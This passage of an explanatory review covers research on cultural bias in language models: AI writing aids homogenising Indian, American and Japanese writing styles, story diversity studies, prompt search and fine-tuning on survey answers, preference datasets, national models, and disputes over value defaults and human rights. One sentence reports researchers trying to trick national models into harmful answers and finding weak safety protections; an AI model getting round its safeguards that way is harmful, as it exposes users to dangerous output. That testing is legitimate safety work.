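The last two rows show that AI moved Indians' writing further towards unaided American writing than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing. The gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is small, though, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report testing whether it could be due to chance. Their significance tests treat thousands of pairs as independent, although the 2,784 pairs without AI come from only 53 people. Indians also took more of their text from the model (53% compared with 42%), so they would probably have moved further even if the suggestions had favoured neither country.

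A second test also suggests that AI made Indian and American writing more alike. A simple program correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written a text 90.6% of the time when the writer worked without AI, and 83.5% of the time when the writer used it. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Emails about leave don't contain cultural references such as biryani or Christmas trees, so the differences AI removed from them were mostly in manner. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

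Some texts written with AI left out the kind of cultural detail that others included when writing without it. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI, described earthen lamps, the worship of cows, and worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An AI-assisted text on the same festival focused on family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth", though it still mentioned oil lamps and fireworks. Another participant, writing without AI, described chicken biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A participant using AI praised the dish for its "rich flavors and spices", a generic description that might suit a reader who had never eaten it.

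The evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival. Agarwal and colleagues call these suggestions Western, although sushi fits better with the bias towards Japan that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found in other models. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian texts written with AI and in none written without it. But 3 of the 24 Indians writing without AI chose Christmas, and 5 of the 36 writing with it did, which is nearly the same share.

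### Drafts that pull Americans towards Japanese manners

A later experiment suggests that people will adopt an unfamiliar style whether it is more or less direct than their own. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three difficult emails to a boss in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

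When writing unaided, the Japanese used significantly more of these markers than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised the American count by 4.90. Drafts in a group's usual style changed its count by only 0.23 for the Japanese and 0.53 for the Americans. In emails disagreeing with the boss, one American writing unaided said bluntly that "we need to stick to our basics", while another, given the apologetic draft, apologized for the inconvenience during a busy schedule.

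Much of this follows from how little people edited. On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails took on its style, and they changed more when the draft was unlike the writer's usual style. The important finding is that people kept so much of the draft when they imagined sending the email to their boss. The sample makes this look more common than it is, because it excluded anyone who did not request both drafts, including more than a third of the Americans.

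The researchers picked the drafts that differed most in style, so this experiment doesn't show what a Japanese employee would get from an ordinary chatbot. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese person who writes in Japanese may therefore get a draft fairly close to local manners. The Indian participants in the earlier experiment wrote in English, so they didn't have this advantage.

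### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known study of variety in AI-assisted writing, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. The study did not compare countries.

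Readers preferred the stories by writers who had access to AI. When writers could get up to five AI ideas, ratings rose by 8.1% for novelty and by 9.0% for usefulness, which included the chances of publication. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most. But the stories in each AI group were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. The stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these rises equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

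Doshi and Hauser compare writing with AI to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using it but readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from. The stories written with AI were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, which suggests that writers stayed close to the ideas they were given.

The result has held up fairly well. Liu and Shu analysed the same stories with three other encoders, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike with all three. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, but with an encoder that is sensitive to length, a smaller effect remained after correcting for the difference, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). One common adjustment reversed the result. It subtracts the average of all the story vectors from each one, then scales the remainders to the same magnitude. AI-assisted stories lie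 close to the average, so their remainders are small and scaling them up mostly magnifies noise. Liu and Shu reasonably treat the reversal as a flaw in the adjustment.

Other experiments have mostly found the same effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that AI assistance reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations. With so few comparisons, the plausible range is wide, from 0.40 to 1.33. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found a larger difference, with essays by people adding two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But their study compared people with a model working alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most such studies leave out the common case of a person who writes with some help from AI.

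The loss of variety also depends on how people use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment using story ideas that a model wrote in the voices of ten different characters. The resulting stories were about as varied as stories people wrote without AI. The original loss may therefore have come from giving everyone ideas from the same prompt.

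In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write 1,000-word stories with ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. Some students only approved or rejected the model's work, some planned the story and left the drafting to the model, and some worked with it throughout. Stories were less varied in genre and content when students only approved or rejected the model's work. These students were told not to contribute ideas, an instruction few people would follow at home, so the result shows the effect of handing over the planning rather than the usual effect of a chatbot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly notes that most studies in the field cover only a few fixed combinations of task, tool and user.

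### Looking for the effect in published text

Experiments last an hour or two, so to see whether writing has changed outside them, researchers compare text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One of the largest comparisons, by Sourati and colleagues, covered 880,000 texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the study found that writing styles converged and became less complex, while the core content stayed the same.

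ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, so there is no similar group of people without it to compare against, and anything else that changed around the same time can look like an effect of AI. Liu had previously reported that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum became more alike after December 2022. Liu and Shu checked this result and found that the average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter texts get lower similarity scores from the encoder, so measured similarity fell as comments shrank and levelled off when they stopped shrinking. The levelling looked like a sudden rise when compared with a forecast of further decline.

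Comment length explained most of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals. When every comment was replaced with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side, 81% of the difference remained. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and length alone accounted for the apparent convergence. Reddit comments also became more alike in weeks with major political events, because people were discussing the same thing. Liu and Shu reviewed 12 studies of change over time, and none of those they could check had corrected its similarity scores for length.

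Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to Kaggle contests between 2019 and 2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a British comic novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 afterwards, reaching 91.9% by May 2026.

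The programs' wording also became more alike, especially in routine details such as variable names, but Burtch found no significant change over time in the methods contestants used. He attributes this to people telling the AI which method they want and leaving the rest to it, so that only the rest converges. The evidence on methods is less clear than the paper's title implies, because in contests where more of the code appeared to come from AI, methods were also slightly more alike, by about half as much as the wording. Contestants also have a strong reason to differ from one another because they are competing, while someone writing an email to a landlord does not.

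For cultural differences, the most relevant observational study is *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which looks for traces of authors' native languages in their English research papers. These traces have become weaker since language models arrived. They weakened even more when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, though the study treats this as an upper limit because few scientists have a model rewrite a whole abstract. The experiment shows that AI can weaken the traces, but not that it caused the decline in published papers. Weaker traces also don't make a paper American in outlook, since an author from Brazil can write standard English and still choose a research question that reflects Brazilian concerns.

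### Text that returns as training data

Agarwal and colleagues fear that the effect could reinforce itself, as people accept Western-leaning suggestions and put the results online, and developers train the next models on that text, making them more Western-leaning. They also warn that small models built from today's large ones could keep the bias after developers have corrected the originals. Many people could be affected, since more than a billion use language models, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes writing, editing and generating ideas as the most common use.

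Evidence supports parts of this argument. The experiments show that people keep much of a model's wording. Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media shows that a large body of uniform text can shift a model's answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* also cites research on model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on model-written text produce increasingly less varied text. The conditions Agarwal and colleagues describe are less severe, because people choose and edit the text they publish, and developers can keep older human writing in the training data. None of these studies follows a cultural bias from a model's suggestion into published text and then into a later model, so the loop remains a plausible forecast.

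In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model proposed. Yet about half of the Indian participants' text came from the model. They kept their subjects but took much of their phrasing from the model, much as Burtch's contestants kept their methods and accepted 42. If that pattern is general, AI is less likely to change which festival someone celebrates than how they describe it. The usual reply to concerns about homogeneity, that people aren't passive, is therefore only partly reassuring, because differences in manner, such as how to ask a boss for leave, are part of culture too.

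People can also ask models for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of metaphors built on the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they couldn't classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and most people won't think to add this instruction. Jiang and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to produce more variety. Variety alone wouldn't remove an American bias, since a model could write ten very different stories and set them all in the United States.

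## Attempts at correction and the dispute over the default

Other researchers have tried to correct this cultural bias. Their methods range from changing only the prompt, which takes the fewest resources, to building a new model, which takes the most. Every attempt needs a target, such as a country's survey answers, and people disagree about the target at least as much as about the method.

### Prompts that a search program writes

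Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's survey answers closer to those of people in that country, but the wording matters. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used DSPy, a software framework that improves prompts by trial and scoring, to search for better wording.

One language model, the proposer, writes candidate instructions. The model under test then answers the cultural map's ten questions for one country after another, and the program measures how far each set of answers is from the country's real position. It looks for the instruction θ that minimises the average distance over N training countries:

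average distance = (1/N) × Σ d(model with θ, country)

In each of five rounds, the team held back a fifth of the countries and scored the winning instruction only on those countries. The table compares the average distances with those for the plain sentence "You are a citizen of [country]."

| Model | No country named | Plain sentence | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
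| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The instruction found by the search beat the plain sentence for four of the five models. It also worked for countries that the program had not tuned it on, so it must have helped the models use information they already had, rather than supplying facts about those countries.

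The last column makes the technique look more effective than it usually was, though, because it shows only the most successful of four combinations of search method and proposer. With the other three, only Llama 4 did much better than it had with the plain sentence. The best combination also needed a large proposer, GPT-OSS 120B.

The effect varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. With the best method, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, which it was already much nearer to. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts made the answers worse for particular countries. All the prompts were in English, and the program optimised for the same ten questions that it used for grading. A shorter distance on the map therefore doesn't show that the model would write better letters for Jordanians or give them better advice.

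### Tuning on survey answers

A prompt has to accompany every request, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Czolgowski and Iyasele, who found that none of their American, Polish and Chinese models did best on its home country, went on to tune two of the three. They divided survey respondents from the United States, Slovakia and China into 63 groups by sex, age and education, with Slovakia standing in for Poland because the latest survey wave had no Polish data. Each model answered one question 100 times as a member of each group: how important God is in one's life, from 1 to 10. They measured the error as the gap between the model's answers and people's answers:

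error = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. Suppose half of a group answers 6 and half answers 10, while the model always answers 6. The group's F(k) and the model's F(k) differ by 0.5 at 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the error is 2/9, or 0.22.

They then picked the five groups that each model had described worst. For Bielik, the Polish model, these were all American, and for Qwen3-4B, from China, they were all Chinese. They trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to other survey questions (1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen). They left out everything about religion so that the models couldn't memorise the answer. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Tuning Bielik took less than 14 minutes on a single processor.

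Bielik's error fell in all five of its target groups, by an average of 16.8%. Qwen's error rose in four of its five target groups, and by 13.9% on average. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how Bielik's answers changed for the other groups.

| Groups | Error before tuning | Error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 American target groups | 0.342 | 0.284 |
| All 17 American groups | 0.288 | 0.277 |
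| 23 Slovak groups | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| 23 Chinese groups | 0.173 | 0.250 |

The tuning pushed Bielik's answers towards higher numbers whichever country the prompt named. This reduced the error for Americans, who average 6.7 on the question, and for Slovaks, who average 6.4, but increased it for the Chinese, who average 2.8. The gain nearly disappeared across all the American groups, and the error rose slightly across all 63 groups.

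Czolgowski and Iyasele describe the effect on the Chinese groups as devastating, with errors 50.2% higher on average. The percentage is large partly because the errors were small to begin with, and even after tuning, Bielik was still slightly more accurate for Chinese people than for Americans. But for Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the error rose from about 0.13 to 0.44, the highest of any group. A developer who checked only the average error across the 58 groups outside the target would have found no statistically significant change, because smaller errors for the Slovak groups offset much of the increase for the Chinese groups.

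After training on questions about other subjects, Bielik improved on a question about God, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned something about American culture. A general tendency to choose higher numbers would explain the improvement about as well, and would also explain the worse results for the Chinese groups. One survey question isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

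### Feedback from more countries

Developers learn which chatbot answers people like from preference data, in which people compare or rate answers. Surveys of opinion on subjects such as abortion or God don't record this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected preference data from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose what to discuss with 21 models, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial issue in their community. They saw up to four answers to their opening message and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

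The work took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so paying the participants cost roughly £16,000 in total, very little by the standards of AI companies. But all the participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

A less obvious problem was that the answers were too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every model offers only secular replies, collecting more ratings will not reveal that some users would prefer a religious one.

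To find out how often this happens, the team, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People chose between replies that leaned towards different ends of the cultural map's two axes. Opinions varied widely within every country, but 21 models answering in English stayed almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis excluded cases where people preferred an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

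Their remedy is to ask one model for four replies "that represent diverse values" in a single request, instead of drawing each reply separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They then trained Llama models to favour a particular set of values, such as traditional ones. With PRISM's original replies, the training hardly worked. With the more varied ones, a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's about 70% to 90% of the time. Because a language model also picked the preferred replies during training, the experiment shows that models can learn different values from varied replies, but not that users liked the results.

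Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a larger dataset, Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of replies compared | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90 |
| Countries with balanced samples | US, Britain | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

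None of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so the dataset leaves out many of the populations for which models are worst at matching survey answers.

Collecting ratings from more people on more varied replies doesn't guarantee that the ratings reflect people's values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the comments people wrote after PRISM conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% cited agreement with their values as a reason for their preference, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The 11.4% is probably too low, because some people may have preferred an answer that matched their values and called it helpful. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by having people rank the values behind their own answers. Their dataset covers more than 700 people in China, Japan,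 South Korea and Singapore.

### Models built for one country or region

Many governments want their own language model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that such a model "codifies your culture". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on models from 2024, using questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources.

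| Questions about | Local model | Score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thailand | Typhoon | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| France | Mistral 123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| China | Qwen2 72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |

Of the local models, only the Chinese one beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country, and with 100 to 227 questions per language, its lead was between four and eight questions. Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters, so GPT-4o is a demanding comparison for it. But Qwen2 7B, a small Chinese model, came within one or two points of the small local models on questions about their own countries. HyperClovaX is the strongest evidence for building models locally, since it beat both Mistral 123B and Qwen2 72B by more than 14 points on questions about Korea.

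Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and found that developers of national models had often neglected even basic safety protections.

These questions test knowledge, and a model can know a country's history without sharing its people's outlook. Local text clearly helps with knowledge, as Takase and Honda found for Japanese, but the evidence on values is less encouraging. In Haslett and colleagues' study, Chinese models answered questions about private morality more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concludes instead that models reflect the values of the country where they were built, but this is hard to reconcile with its own finding that DeepSeek didn't match Chinese values. Yao and colleagues' comparison included regional models, among them version 4.5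 of SEA-LION, Singapore's model for South-East Asia. Telling the models whom to imitate helped, but their answers were still further from a community's than those of a small random sample of its members.

Training data in a language may also not reflect the culture of its speakers. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which a model tuned on Japanese moral judgements written in English did better on Japanese morality than one tuned on Western judgements written in Japanese. This matters for projects such as Apertus, the Swiss model with text in more than a thousand languages, and Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre leads for Latin America. If much of the text in a language is translated or imitates English sources, a model can become fluent in it without reflecting its speakers' culture any better. To distinguish fluency from cultural fit, researchers would have to compare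 a regional model with a general one of the same size on both local facts and local opinion.

Building a model from scratch is too expensive for most countries. OpenAI offers to adapt its own models instead, and its *Our approach to localization* describes a trial version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI published principles for such adaptations in February 2026. An adapted model is likely to keep much of the original's cultural bias, and a foreign company still controls it.

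### What a chatbot should assume

All of these methods can shift a model's responses, but none of them determines what the target should be. Researchers who score models by their distance from a country's average treat that average as the target, at least implicitly. Yao and colleagues want models to match the whole spread of judgements within a community, which is more demanding.

Comparing a model with a national average hides disagreement within the country. If 80% of people answer 1 on a ten-point question and 20% answer 10, the average is 2.8, so a model that always answers 3 looks almost perfect even though nobody gave that answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele's measure, which uses the full distribution of answers, gives that model an error of 0.33, but gives a model that always repeats the majority's answer of 1 an error of only 0.20. To score zero, a model has to answer 10 a fifth of the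 time and 1 the rest of the time. That is appropriate for simulating an opinion poll, but in a chatbot it would mean that the moral advice each user gets is chosen at random.

In Yao and colleagues' data, groups of different age, sex, region or ethnicity within a country differed by an average of 0.306 on a values questionnaire, nearly as much as the average of 0.354 between countries. Some of the within-country figure must be noise, since each country had fewer than 200 participants to divide into groups. The models' imitations resembled people under 45 more than older people, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

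A person's questionnaire answers also give a model little information about what that person wants in a given situation. Yao and colleagues used questionnaire answers to predict which of two values each person would put first in a concrete case, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the four countries, people put conformity ahead of independence on questions of law and justice, but put independence far ahead on choices about their own lives.

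Other researchers would have a chatbot present several views, which they call Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. This suits a question like whether euthanasia should be legal. But someone has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include, and that decision needs a standard of its own. Presenting a range of views also doesn't help much when a person has to act soon, and it can miss what people disagree about. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake of accuracy and the second for public order.

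A third approach leaves the choice to the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends letting people direct the model on the grounds that the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpinionGPT, a research project that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, went further and trained eleven add-ons for one model, each with the outlook of a different group, so that users could pick one. This respects people who know what they want, but the model still needs a default for those who haven't chosen, and the dispute is over that default. Many users will never change it, and steering by prompt is unreliable even when they try. Some may not care whether the model shares their values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with wide disagreement, and rated factual accuracy and similar qualities at 86 to 89.

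OpenAI also limits what users can choose. Its *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount", which amounts to a common minimum standard across cultures. The usual complaint is that this standard is itself Western. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that early work on making models harmless often took a Western perspective. Regional declarations in Africa, the Arab world and South-East Asia have since affirmed many of the same rights, so the complaint is stronger against particular interpretations of the standard than against the idea of having one. The standard also leaves most everyday questions open, such as how bluntly to disagree with one's boss.

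### When a tolerant answer counts as an error

Human rights and national opinion can conflict. One of the ten questions behind the cultural map asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If people in a country average 2 and a model answers 9, the model is 7 points away. A developer who wants to reduce the model's cultural distance would have to make it less tolerant. But UNESCO counted hostile text about gay people as bias, so a developer who follows UNESCO would avoid that change.

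In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) applied both standards to the same answers. They gave the World Values Survey to five models, all now old. One score measures how much more the models' answers resembled those of Western countries than those of other countries. For the other, three language models decided by majority vote whether each answer violated a human rights declaration.

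| Model | Lean towards Western countries | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the South-East Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers grows as models represent more cultures. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the trend is uneven. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five, did about as well as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worst of all the models under the South-East Asian declaration.

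The conflict is much clearer in single questions. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Measured by closeness, the model's answer is biased towards New Zealand, and to bring it closer to Tajikistan, the model would have to say that wife-beating is sometimes justifiable. Hardly any critics of Anglo-American bias want that. A distance score can't distinguish this kind of gap from a real fault, such as assuming that everybody celebrates Christmas.

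Developers could drop the disputed questions from the target. Czolgowski and Iyasele left out homosexuality and abortion because models might refuse to answer. But countries differ widely on these questions, so a map without them would make the world look more uniform than it is. Keeping them is also risky, because a search program uses only the total distance. GPT-OSS 120B's large move towards Jordan was mainly along the axis with tolerance at one end, so less tolerant answers may well account for part of the gain.

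Putting human rights first would settle the question about wife-beating, but it would settle less about homosexuality, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't mention. United Nations human rights bodies interpret the ban on discrimination as covering sexual orientation, and a number of governments reject that interpretation. A company that adopts human rights as a minimum standard therefore has to take a side, even if it says it doesn't adjudicate morality.

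### Describing a view and endorsing it

Much of the conflict disappears if a model can report an opinion without adopting it. Someone who asks what most Jordanians think about homosexuality should get an accurate account, including widespread disapproval. A gay Jordanian who asks whether there is something wrong with him should not get that disapproval as the chatbot's own view. Survey data is a good standard for the first answer but not the second. On this view, a prompt that asks a model to predict a population's answers tests its knowledge, so a closer match to the survey is better. When the prompt names no country, a tolerant answer does not misreport any population's opinion.

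This is the best reply available, but current tests often blur the distinction between describing something and approving of it. UNESCO's "was regarded as" prompts did so, and Zhou and colleagues' judges made a similar error. When GPT-4 said that opposition candidates were "fairly often" kept from running, the judges counted the answer as a violation of political rights, although it described an abuse without approving of it.

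Training can also blur this distinction. When Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik to describe certain Americans more accurately, the model also began to describe Chinese people as more religious. If training on one group changes how a model describes another, training on what a population thinks might also change what the model says in its own voice. A developer would need to test for that separately.

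Advice is harder still, because it can't be purely descriptive. If the gay Jordanian asks whether to tell his parents, a useful answer has to consider how they are likely to react and how that could harm him. Recommending openness without considering this could put him in danger, and would show the Anglo-American bias that critics object to. But a model can use national opinion to help predict his family's reaction, and give that reaction a lot of weight as one fact about his situation, without treating it as a moral reason for him to be ashamed.

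A proposed version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates shows how a default can meet neither standard. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI was discussing a model with G42, an Emirati AI company, that would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. According to one person who worked on the project, the country hoped the model would follow the monarchy's political line, which is not the same as matching residents' opinions. Sherwood News' *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE that prohibits LGBTQ* adds that the restrictions could prohibit discussion of LGBTQ subjects.

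A chatbot that refuses to mention gay people writes nothing hostile about them, so it would pass a test like UNESCO's. On the cultural map, its refusal would be missing data. But it couldn't describe local opinion or help the man wondering what to tell his parents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that the ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with changes to comply with local law. It would also show a notice when content breaks the rules, so a user who sees the notice would at least know that something is missing.
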